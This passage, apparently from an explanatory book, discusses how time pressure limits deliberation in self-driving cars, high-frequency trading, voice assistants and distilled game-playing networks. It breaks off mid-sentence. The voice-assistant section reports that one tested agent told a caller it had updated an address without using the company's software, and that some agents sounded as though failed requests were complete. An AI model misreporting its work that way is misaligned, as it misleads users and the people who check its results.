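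Waymo's cars can also ask a person for help. According to the company, remote staff see the car's camera images, answer its questions and can suggest a lane or path, but the car's software keeps control and may reject the advice. If the connection takes a quarter of a second each way and the person needs five seconds to understand the scene and reply, a car travelling at 13 metres per second (about 30 miles per hour) covers about 70 metres before the reply arrives. Remote staff can therefore help a car that has stopped at a confusing roadblock, but they can't react in time to stop a moving car from hitting someone who steps off the kerb. A driver who has to take over from inside the car also needs time to understand what is happening.

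### The one-second wait in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

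| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changed to "other" and planned to steer around a stationary object |
| 1.2 | It changed back to "bicycle", recognised an emergency and began a one-second wait |
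| 0.2 | The wait ended, and the car began to slow gently and alerted the operator |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The system detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away, so slow sensors weren't the problem. Each time her classification changed, the software ignored her previous movements when it predicted her path. It therefore treated her as a stationary object, or as a vehicle or bicycle travelling in its own lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. After detecting her, the system took more than four seconds to recognise an emergency, far longer than any computation in the table of driving models except the form-filling.

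Uber had added the one-second wait because its developers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The wait gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. But the operator was watching a video on a mobile device, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), and the car's default during the wait was to continue without emergency braking.

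A rough calculation shows how much that second mattered. At 18 metres per second (40 miles per hour), a car that is 1.2 seconds from impact has 21.6 metres left. If it brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 23.1 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 4.6 metres per second. It also reaches her 0.7 seconds later than it would without braking, enough time for a person to walk about another metre. If the car waits a second and then brakes equally hard, it has only 3.6 metres left and hits her at about 16.5 metres per second.

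But removing the wait might not have been enough. Uber's system braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently and sounded an alert, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. By the time the system recognised the emergency, its permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash.

In the RSS formula, the time a car spends checking a hazard counts as response time unless it brakes while checking. Adding one second to a response time of 151 ms would raise the safe gap in the earlier example from 40 to 84 metres. A car can avoid much of this increase by braking gently at the first sign of danger and releasing the brakes if the alarm is false.

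According to Fortune (2019), Uber later changed the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 18 metres per second, the car would then have been at least 72 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in time by braking at about 2.3 metres per second squared, a third of the rate in the emergency calculation.

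## How does competition on speed limit deliberation in trading?

When a price changes on a stock exchange, a trading program has until a rival's order arrives to act on the change. Modern exchanges process orders one at a time, in the sequence they arrive, so the first program to react usually gets the trade. Firms keep buying faster computers to beat one another, which leaves all of them less time to act.

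*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes competition on speed as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Investing in speed lets a firm profit from slower rivals and avoid losing money to faster ones. When every firm invests, competition removes the extra profit, but they all still pay for the equipment.

### A race over an outdated quote

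Suppose a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell, is offering 1,000 shares of a fund that follows the S&P 500 at $100.00 each. The price of a futures contract on the same index then jumps in Chicago, which makes each share of the fund worth $100.02.

- The news reaches the market maker and several rival firms at almost the same time. The offer at $100.00 is now stale.
- The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer. Each rival's program sends an order to buy at $100.00, usually with an instruction to discard the order if the exchange can't fill it immediately.
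- The exchange checks the messages and puts them in a single queue.
- The exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, processes the first message. If it is a rival's order, that firm gets the shares for $20 less than they are worth. If it is the cancellation, nobody does.
- The other messages fail. If a rival won, the market maker learns that it was too late to cancel.

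Market makers' offers stay in place by default, so they lose money whenever they react too slowly. To cover these losses, they charge a little more when they sell and pay a little less when they buy, which passes part of the cost on to other investors.

### Races measured in microseconds

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they show who won a trade but not whether others were racing for it. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete record of messages, including failures. The record covered 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages.

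The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second to be a response to the first. The fastest firms needed 29 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) to respond to a message from the exchange.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
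| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share (the 100 largest companies) | 537, or about one per minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5–10 µs |
| Median gap | 46 µs |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average value of winning a race | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

In about 4% of races, the first message to arrive lost, because small random delays inside the exchange were longer than the gap between the messages.

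The races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value they trade, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading with market makers by 17%. Their results imply that about $5 billion a year is at stake in such races in share trading worldwide. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It assumes that other countries' markets resemble London's in 2015, and it excludes futures, bonds and currencies.

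*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) finds a peak at about 29 µs in the distribution of times between successive events on an exchange. It attributes the peak to programs that decide within a few microseconds and spend the rest of the time waiting for messages to travel. The data come from a public feed, so they don't show how many competitors were too slow.

*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the delay between the two steps of a type of arbitrage (trading that profits from inconsistent prices) on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. At first, trading was most concentrated at delays of 70–80 ms. In the last few months of the data, almost all of this trading had a delay of less than 10 ms. Over that period, a program that took 50 ms would have gone from being faster than most of its rivals to being slower than nearly all of them.

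### What fits into a few microseconds

The winner of a typical race beats the loser by 5–10 µs, which is too short for written reasoning and allows almost no search. Celeris-1, the fastest language model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, takes about 630 µs to generate one token. A search that examines a million positions per second can examine only ten in 10 µs, too few to check each of 30 options even one step ahead.

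That leaves time for a fixed rule, such as buying when the futures price has risen by a certain amount, or for a very small model. According to Aquilina and colleagues, firms build trading algorithms directly into hardware instead of running them as software. They also shorten the other parts of the latency budget by placing their computers beside the exchange's and sending data between cities by microwave. A slow firm can lose in those parts before its program has computed anything. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites US data from 2015–2016 in which prices reached users of the combined public feed about 1,128 µs after they changed, while direct feeds took tens of microseconds.

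Extra computation causes longer delays when the market is busy. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) studied more than a year of data from the Chicago futures exchange CME. The exchange sends at most one packet of data every 7.5 µs, so a program that handles each packet faster than that never falls behind. Maciejewski's own software took about 1 µs to read a price update and record it, before making any trading decision. In simulations with the real data, a program that needed 16 µs per packet took about 32 µs or more in the slowest 1% of cases. Doubling the computation to 32 µs per packet made those cases four to five times as slow, at 130–160 µs or more, because packets arrived in bursts and had to wait in a queue.

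Even useful analysis may not be worth the delay, by the rule for the value of a computation. In the London data, about 20% of races were unprofitable when measured one second later. Suppose a firm gains £3 from 80% of the races it wins and loses £2 on the rest, for an average of £2. A model that identified every bad race in advance would let the firm skip those races, raising the average to £2.40 across all the races it wins now. The firm would at least break even only if it could still win five-sixths of those races. But in half of all races, the first loser was no more than 46 µs behind the winner, so a firm whose model took 46 µs would lose about half of the races it wins now.

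Firms can still plan before a race starts. People and slower models can decide which shares to watch, how far a price has to move before a fast program reacts, and how much money to risk. The program then applies those settings without reconsidering them.

In trading, language models mostly do slower work. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies and describes agents that look for signals that predict prices, divide money among investments and control risk. An agent that plans to hold a share for months loses little by thinking for a minute. It is less clear whether these agents make money. The studies reported explicit trading costs for only 47 of the 80 systems with the most complete tests, so some of the profits might disappear in a real market.

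### Faster models against better ones

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy a language model should give up for speed when it competes with others. Their models took about 0.1 to 1.3 seconds to respond. The best trading model took 713 ms, more than 15,000 times the median gap in the London races, so the experiment provides little evidence about real high-frequency trading.

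The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and stored their numbers with 16, 8 or 4 bits. Their method, FPX, mixes 8-bit and 4-bit layers in the same model. It measures how much each layer's output changes at 4 bits and compresses the least affected layers first.

The trading test, HFTBench, replays one day of prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares in one-second steps. The agent starts with $10,000. When the gap between the buying and selling price exceeds 2%, the model decides whether to trade. The simulator gives the fastest agent the best price and worsens the price steadily as the delay grows. In the other test, StreetFighter, each pair of models fights 40 matches in the video game.

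The table shows how compressing more layers affects the model that did best in each test. The win rate is against an uncompressed 16-bit version of the same model.

| Layers stored with 4 bits | Trading, 14 billion parameters: delay (ms) | Daily return | Street Fighter, 3 billion parameters: delay (ms) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 8-bit) | 801 | 23.1% | 222 | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 | 26.5% | 207 | 77.5% |
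| 30% | – | – | 200 | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 | 12.9% | 192 | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 | 0% | 178 | 12.5% |
| 80% | 503 | 0% | 153 | 0% |

In both tests, a moderate speed-up improved results, but further compression harmed the model's decisions more than the extra speed helped. *Street Fighter* also accepts only about five actions per second, so a model gains nothing by responding in less than 200 ms.

Different models did best in the two tests. In trading, the 14-billion-parameter model made a profit even at 16-bit precision, with a delay of 1.3 seconds. The 7-billion-parameter model was at least twice as fast but lost money at every precision in the main results. It lost 3.3% with a delay of 619 ms and 12.9% with a delay of 394 ms, so responding faster did not make up for its bad trades. In *Street Fighter*, the largest model did worst because it was too slow. The smallest was the fastest, but its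 moves were too poor to win consistently.

These results depend heavily on the design of the tests. HFTBench's price formula has a built-in reward for speed, so it can't measure how much speed is worth in a real market. The test covers two stocks on one day, and a 26% return in a day is not a realistic estimate of what a trading firm could earn. In *Street Fighter*, the rise in win rate from 72.5% to 80% amounts to three extra wins in 40 matches.

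### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators traced the fall partly to a program selling a large number of S&P 500 futures contracts for an investment firm. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

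High-frequency traders bought the first contracts the program sold, then resold them and began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next, even if many of the 100,000 were the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The program followed its rule exactly, but the rule treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers.

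At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The recovery began before the selling program ended at 2:51.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and had an interest in defending its safeguard, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change and cancel orders. A single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. But five seconds is long enough for a program to do far more than apply a fixed rule, and is more than 100,000 times the median gap in the London races.

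### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital traded for 45 minutes while employees tried to stop it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, published a detailed account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. That server still contained an old program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had traded enough shares. Knight had since moved the code that counted the traded shares and had never retested the program.

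On 1 August, new orders activated the old program, which sent small orders without stopping. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 per second. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system continued to trade. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old program on those servers too.

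An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop new orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which would have passed $2 million in less than a second if they grew at a steady rate. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

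The staff had also missed an earlier chance to prevent the losses. From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old program. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Oversight of fast systems therefore depends on early warnings that are hard to overlook, as well as on automatic limits.

### Rules that slow the race

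A trading halt gives people and slower programs time to respond, but only after prices have moved sharply. In June 2010, the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The right length for a halt depends on the cause of the fall. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee concluded that CME's five-second pause had worked well in the Flash Crash but might be too short after major news. A halt in one market also leaves related markets running. On 6 May 2010, the shares of Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture continued to fall after the futures price had begun to rise, according to CME Group.

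A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders, such as the 350 µs delay at the US exchange IEX. If every message is delayed equally, the fastest firm still arrives first. A speed bump protects a stale offer only if the offer can be changed without the delay, for example because the exchange exempts cancellations or updates certain prices itself. If cancellations are exempt, a market maker that needs 300 µs to react could withdraw its offer before a rival that reacts in 10 µs could take it.

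Another version delays each firm's messages by a different amount so that they all arrive together. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) objects that this makes everyone trade at the speed of the most distant participant. Delays can also move the competition on speed to other exchanges. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model in which a delay on one exchange concentrates better-informed traders on a faster one.

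Frequent batch auctions go further by removing most of the advantage of being slightly faster. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them as simultaneous and fills them at a single price. Suppose it holds an auction every 100 ms. A firm that is 10 µs faster than its rival benefits only if news arrives so late in the interval that the firm can make the next auction and the rival can't, which happens about once in 10,000 times. A program that spends an extra 10 ms on analysis misses the next auction only one time in ten. If several firms want the market maker's stale offer at $100.00, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $100.02, so the market maker keeps most of the $20.

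The main objection to periodic auctions is that prices can't respond to news between them. Aldridge describes evidence from Taiwan's stock exchange, which shortened the interval between auctions from 25 to 5 seconds between 2010 and 2014 and switched to continuous trading in 2020. After the switch, trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little change in accuracy for large ones. Faster traders received more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. This is evidence against auctions several seconds apart, but much weaker evidence against intervals of 100 ms, which would delay prices far less and still remove most of the advantage of being a few microseconds faster.

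Auctions that run beside a continuous market may also depend on it for their prices. The European Union's markets regulator found that 99.9% of orders in such auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere. If every exchange switched to auctions, those prices would have to come from the auctions themselves.

Exchanges have little incentive to adopt batch auctions, because they earn money by selling faster access, as *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* points out. An exchange that switched would give up income from the firms that pay most for speed.

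## How do voice assistants reason without keeping people waiting?

A voice assistant can avoid long silences by reasoning while someone is talking, or by having a fast model keep the conversation going while a slower one works out the answer. In human conversation, the gap between speakers averages about 200 ms across ten languages (Stivers et al., 2009). A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces 20 tokens in that time.

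### Turn-taking and spoken words

The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature chained three models. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud, so their delays added up. Later models processed speech directly but still relied on a turn detector, a small model that judges when the user has finished speaking. The detector can cut the user off if it guesses too early or make the assistant seem slow if it guesses too late (Uberti and Malkani, 2026, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*). The large model could start only after the detector had decided. If a detector waits for 500 ms of silence, the response is already later than the average human reply before the model has generated anything.

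A voice model that starts talking before it has finished reasoning also can't take back what it has said, much as a robot can't change the first few movements of an action chunk. It can correct itself aloud, but that takes time and may confuse the listener. A text model can avoid this by trying an approach, abandoning it and showing only the final answer.

### Voice and text models in 2025

In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this commitment conflicts with complex reasoning. Their benchmark, VERA, contains 2,931 spoken tasks adapted from text benchmarks in competition mathematics, web research, graduate-level science, long documents and factual recall. They left out questions that need a diagram or contain too many details to remember, and rewrote the rest so a synthetic voice could read them aloud.

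GPT-5, a text model, solved 74.8% of the mathematics problems, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime solved 6.1%. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the time to the first sound or, for text models, the first token.

| System | Mathematics | Factual recall | Average of five subjects | First response (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi (voice) | 0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.13 |
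| Gemini 2.5 Flash (voice) | 3.5% | 17.0% | 10.3% | 0.87 |
| GPT-realtime (voice) | 6.1% | 27.4% | 11.3% | 2.69 |
| LiveAnswer (GPT-5 with a separate narrator) | 59.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o (text) | 10.4% | 37.5% | 16.5% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5, low effort (text) | 74.8% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 4.54 |
| GPT-5, high effort (text) | 63.5% | 49.5% | 54.0% | 35.9 |

Of the six voice systems that respond within 1.5 seconds, only Gemini scored near 10%. The other five averaged less than 1.5%, so the plateau near 10% that Lin and colleagues describe is closer to a ceiling.

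The comparison with GPT-4o suggests that speech explains only part of the gap. GPT-4o writes text but doesn't reason at length, and it solved only 10.4% of the mathematics problems. GPT-5 beat it by about 64 percentage points, nearly as much as the 69 points by which it beat GPT-realtime. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of speech because the systems differ in design and training. Those differences also prevent them from isolating the effect of latency. GPT-realtime took more than twice as long as GPT-4o to respond and still did worse.

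In tests of the voice model Audio Flamingo 3, turning on its thinking mode increased the time to its first response from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. This is weak evidence about thinking in general, since the model solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode.

### Different designs, different errors

Lin and colleagues built LiveAnswer to separate thinking from speaking. GPT-5 reasons, and a faster model periodically turns its reasoning into speech. In mathematics, LiveAnswer scored far higher than any other voice system but 15.7 points below GPT-5 alone. The researchers attribute most of that gap to the faster model, which introduced contradictions. On long documents, where the answer had to match the text exactly, LiveAnswer scored 0.2%, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5. Almost all of LiveAnswer's 10.5-second delay came from transcribing the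 question, so a better transcription system could shorten it considerably.

The researchers then had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers into 16 types of error. GPT-realtime and Gemini gave up or strayed from the question less often than the average system, but tended to finish with a fluent but wrong answer. LiveAnswer's failures were 27 percentage points more likely than average to contain unsupported facts and 22 points more likely to contain contradictions. Moshi often answered a different question, and another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, often failed to reach an answer.

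Listeners can easily tell when an assistant has given up or changed the subject, but a fluent wrong answer is harder to detect, especially in speech, where they can't reread the reasoning.

### What an extra second bought in 2026

Developers who use GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released in May 2026, can choose among five levels of reasoning effort. The default is the second lowest, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). Artificial Analysis tested the model on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. The tasks include counting the fruit in a list and working out whether a series of steps leads back to the start.

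At minimal effort, GPT-Realtime-2 answered 71.8% correctly and took 1.12 seconds to produce its first audio. At high effort, it answered 96.6% correctly and took 2.33 seconds, as *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported at the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) confirmed the longer delay in June. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points per extra second. By the rule for when to stop thinking, high effort is worthwhile if avoiding a second of silence matters less than gaining those 20 points.

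That trade-off has since almost disappeared from the measurements. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* still listed minimal effort at 71.8% and 1.12 seconds. High effort still scored 96.6%, but its delay was now only 1.14 seconds. The service may have become faster, or the model may now start speaking before it has finished reasoning. Artificial Analysis measures the time to the first sound, even if that sound isn't part of the answer.

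Minimal reasoning was also worse than none. GPT-Realtime-1.5, an older model that doesn't reason before it speaks, scored 81.4% and responded in 0.81 seconds.

Big Bench Audio is much easier than VERA, so these scores don't show that voice models have closed the gap in VERA. OpenAI's voice model from August 2025 scored 83.3% on Big Bench Audio, and it appears to be the same model that solved 6.1% of VERA's mathematics problems.

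### Customer service by phone

A phone agent has to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A simulated caller might ask to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address in the same call. The agent had to follow the company's policies and use its software, and it passed only if the company's records were correct at the end.

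| Agent | Clear speech | Noise, accents and interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% |

On the same tasks in text, GPT-5 succeeded 85% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, succeeded 54% of the time. With clear speech, the best voice agent almost matched GPT-4.1. Ray and colleagues didn't vary how long the agents could think, so the results don't show how much of the remaining gap with GPT-5 comes from time pressure.

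Many calls failed at the first step because the agent misheard a name or email address, even when the caller spelled it out. Others failed because of poor reasoning. One agent told the caller that it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't used the company's software at all.

The agents also had trouble taking turns. OpenAI's agent responded to every caller and reacted in 0.9 seconds on average, but it ignored only 6% of coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people. Google's was better at ignoring these but failed to respond to much of what callers said to it.

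Scores have risen quickly since then. *𝜏-voice*, from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best score rose from 30% for an August 2025 model to 67% for an April 2026 model, mostly because xAI added reasoning to its voice model. The same xAI model scored 52.1% when Artificial Analysis ran the test, so small differences between leaderboards mean little. The next table shows results from the November leaderboard.

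| System | First audio (seconds) | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal effort | 1.12 | 71.8% | 30.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high effort | 1.14 | 96.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low effort | 1.24 | 89.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium effort | 1.34 | 90.1% | 74.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 | 98.5% | 71.6% |
| Phonic 1, high effort | 0.61 | 98.9% | 79.9% |

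Phonic 1 was the fastest system in this table and scored highest on both tests, but it still took about three times as long as a person usually does to start speaking.

The two GPT-Live rows use the same voice model with different slower models behind it. The stronger combination's task completion rate was 15 percentage points higher, and its first sound came only 0.1 seconds later. Each result comes from a single trial, but we would expect this difference if the slower model does most of the reasoning.

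### How GPT-Live divides the work

GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) in July, is full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. It therefore needs no separate turn detector. Like AgileThinker and the two-speed robots, it pairs a fast model with a slow one:

1. The voice model receives a continuous stream of sound. Many times per second, it decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call for help.
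2. It answers simple questions itself. If a request needs a web search, careful reasoning or a change to someone's records, it hands the request to a slower model.
3. The slower model works out what the user wants from the conversation, then reasons and uses any tools it needs.
4. Meanwhile, the voice model keeps listening and can go on talking.
5. When the result arrives, the voice model works it into the conversation.

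At launch, the slower model was GPT-5.5. Since September, developers have been able to choose another, such as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

The improvement was largest on tasks that need the slower model. With high reasoning effort, GPT-Live scored 84.2% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 45.3% for ChatGPT's previous voice mode. On a test of finding obscure facts online, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%. Both comparisons come from OpenAI's own tests, and *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that the company published no latency measurements with them.

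Each part of this system has its own latency budget. Sound has to arrive on schedule or the user hears a gap, so OpenAI keeps it separate from searches and other slow work, which can then run late without interrupting the voice. According to Uberti and Malkani, the engineers also rewrote the software that delivers the sound, and its delay in the slowest 5% of cases is now about what the typical delay used to be. Starting a call takes one round trip across the network instead of six. If a round trip takes 50 ms, that saves 250 ms.

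The slower model has more time to respond, but its answer still has to arrive before the conversation changes subject. Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". They shortened the wait partly by limiting how much the slower model reasons and writes, so GPT-Live still gives up some reasoning for speed. Pipecat, software for building voice assistants on models such as GPT-Live, abandons a request after 120 seconds by default and sends the voice model a message that the work couldn't be completed.

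### Thinking while listening or speaking

People speak much more slowly than a model can generate text. The questions in VERA are spoken at an average of 173 words per minute, and a mathematics problem takes 44 seconds to read aloud. A model that generates 100 tokens per second could produce 4,400 tokens in that time.

Acting before a caller finishes speaking is risky because the end of a request can change its meaning. In one of OpenAI's test cases, a caller asks for a table on August 7 and then says "sorry, August 6". A model that had already looked up tables for August 7 would have wasted that work, and one that had already booked a table would have booked the wrong date. GPT-Live prepares more safely by opening a session with the slower model when the call begins and having it process the information already available, so that it can start sooner on the first request.

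An assistant can also think while it speaks. At 173 words per minute, a 20-word sentence takes about 7 seconds, enough time for 700 tokens of reasoning about what to say next. Lin and colleagues cite research on models that reason in chunks, computing the next chunk while the user hears the previous one. Robots do something similar when they compute new movements while carrying out old ones. But the assistant has to choose its first sentence before most of the reasoning is done, so it should begin with something that will be true whatever it concludes.

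Filler such as "let me check that" meets this condition. A recorded test call in an OpenAI guide shows how filler divides the wait. A simulated caller has just given the last details for a restaurant booking.

| Seconds after the caller stops | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | The voice model hands over the request |
| 1.8 | It tells the caller that it is checking |
| 5.1 | It begins to confirm the booking |

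The filler shortened the caller's longest silence to 2.7 seconds, from what would have been 5.1, but the booking took just as long. The caller still waited nine times as long for the filler as people wait, on average, for a human reply, though the test's audio buffer may account for a few hundred milliseconds of that wait.

Filler makes latency figures harder to interpret. The guide's average response time of 1.5 seconds for this call counts any spoken reply, including "checking that now". A designer who wants to know how long callers wait for an answer has to measure that separately.

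### What the fast model may say or do

OpenAI advises developers to have the voice model wait for the slower model's result before it states a price, confirms a booking or reports that an action is complete. Until then, the voice model can acknowledge the request, ask for missing details or answer from information it already has, such as a restaurant's opening hours.

The voice model also has little power to act alone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), at launch it could not run code and had broad access to tools only through the slower models. When other companies build applications with GPT-Live, their own software controls permissions and records. If the voice model speaks too soon, it can mislead the caller, but it normally can't make the booking by itself.

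Misleading the caller can still do harm. Someone wrongly told that their flight has been changed may hang up and miss it. Artificial Analysis (August 2026) reported that some voice agents sounded as though they had completed a request when the last step had failed. The model people most liked talking to completed only 74.6% of its tasks, compared with 94.7% for the most successful model. People's ratings of a conversation are therefore a poor check on whether the assistant did what it said.

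### When the two models disagree

Suppose the voice model tells a caller that a restaurant closes at ten, and the slower model finds that it closes at nine. The voice model then has to correct itself aloud, and the caller may already have made plans. Uberti and Malkani describe how the slower model's results reach the conversation but not how the system resolves such a conflict.

OpenAI's advice to wait prevents some of these conflicts, but only if the voice model decides to hand the question to the slower model. It may instead answer confidently and be wrong. Developers can influence this decision through instructions. In the newer version of τ-Voice, for example, GPT-Live's voice model gets extra instructions to leave reasoning and tool use to the slower model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Handing over every question would avoid more mistakes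 but slow down simple answers.

The voice model can also misstate a correct answer from the slower model. In Pipecat's version, the voice model relays results in its own words, so it could change a date or leave out a condition. LiveAnswer's contradictions arose at a similar step. OpenAI's guide recommends checking what the software did separately from what the assistant said, because one can be right when the other is wrong.

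Sometimes the caller causes the disagreement by changing a request while the slower model is still working on it. If the caller switches from August 7 to August 6 after the handover, the slower model still has the old date. The voice model receives the correction immediately, but it may be too late to stop the booking. A developer can reduce this risk by having the assistant read the details back and wait for a yes before it changes any records, though this adds several seconds to the call.

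## How much planning can a trained network store?

A trained network can store enough planning to play fast chess at grandmaster level against people without running a search, though adding a search makes such networks much stronger. To build one, developers have a slow planner choose actions in many situations before deployment, then train the network to predict those choices, a process called distillation. The planner may spend seconds or hours on each situation, but the finished network answers in a short, fixed time. Distillation changes the network itself, whereas the slow teacher in Pan and colleagues' games left written instructions for its student.

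### A search that teaches a network

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced a training loop called expert iteration. The expert is a tree search, and its apprentice is a neural network. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a varied set of positions.
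2. The expert searches from each position and records the result.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those results from the position alone.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

The expert in Hex simulates 10,000 games from each position and returns most often to the moves that do well. If 6,000 simulations begin with one move and 3,000 with another, the apprentice learns to give those moves probabilities of 60% and 30%. An apprentice trained on these probabilities predicted the expert's choice about as often as one trained only on the chosen move, but it was about 50 Elo rating points stronger, enough to score 57% against the other.

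In the fourth step, the search adds a bonus to its score for each move:

bonus = 100 × apprentice's probability for the move / (number of times the search has tried it + 1)

A move with a 60% probability starts with a bonus of 60. After 100 tries the bonus falls to about 0.6, so simulation results increasingly determine which move the search examines next.

After training on 400,000 positions, the apprentice network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. One pass through the network therefore chose moves about as well as a search using 10,000 simulated games. However, those simulations used random moves, so the original search was fairly weak. When the network guided the search, it beat the original search in 97% of games, even though running the network halved its speed. A search with twice as many simulations but no network won only 56% of games against the original.

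*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, uses a version of this loop. The program plays games against itself using search, and its network learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the value of each position. In later games, the search uses the predicted probabilities to decide which moves to examine and the predicted values to judge positions without playing to the end.

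### The dispute over universal plans

AI researchers were already arguing in the 1980s about how much planning a system could do in advance. In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed working out what a robot should do in every possible situation. He called the result a universal plan. The robot would then only have to read its sensors and look up the action. In his example, a baby wanders among a robot's blocks and knocks them over, and the universal plan includes an action for whatever the baby does.

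Matthew Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) objected that such plans would be far too large. If a robot has n sensors that each report yes or no, there are 2^n possible situations. Even if the plan only says whether to act or wait, there are 2^(2^n) different plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that an engineer could build from g logic gates:

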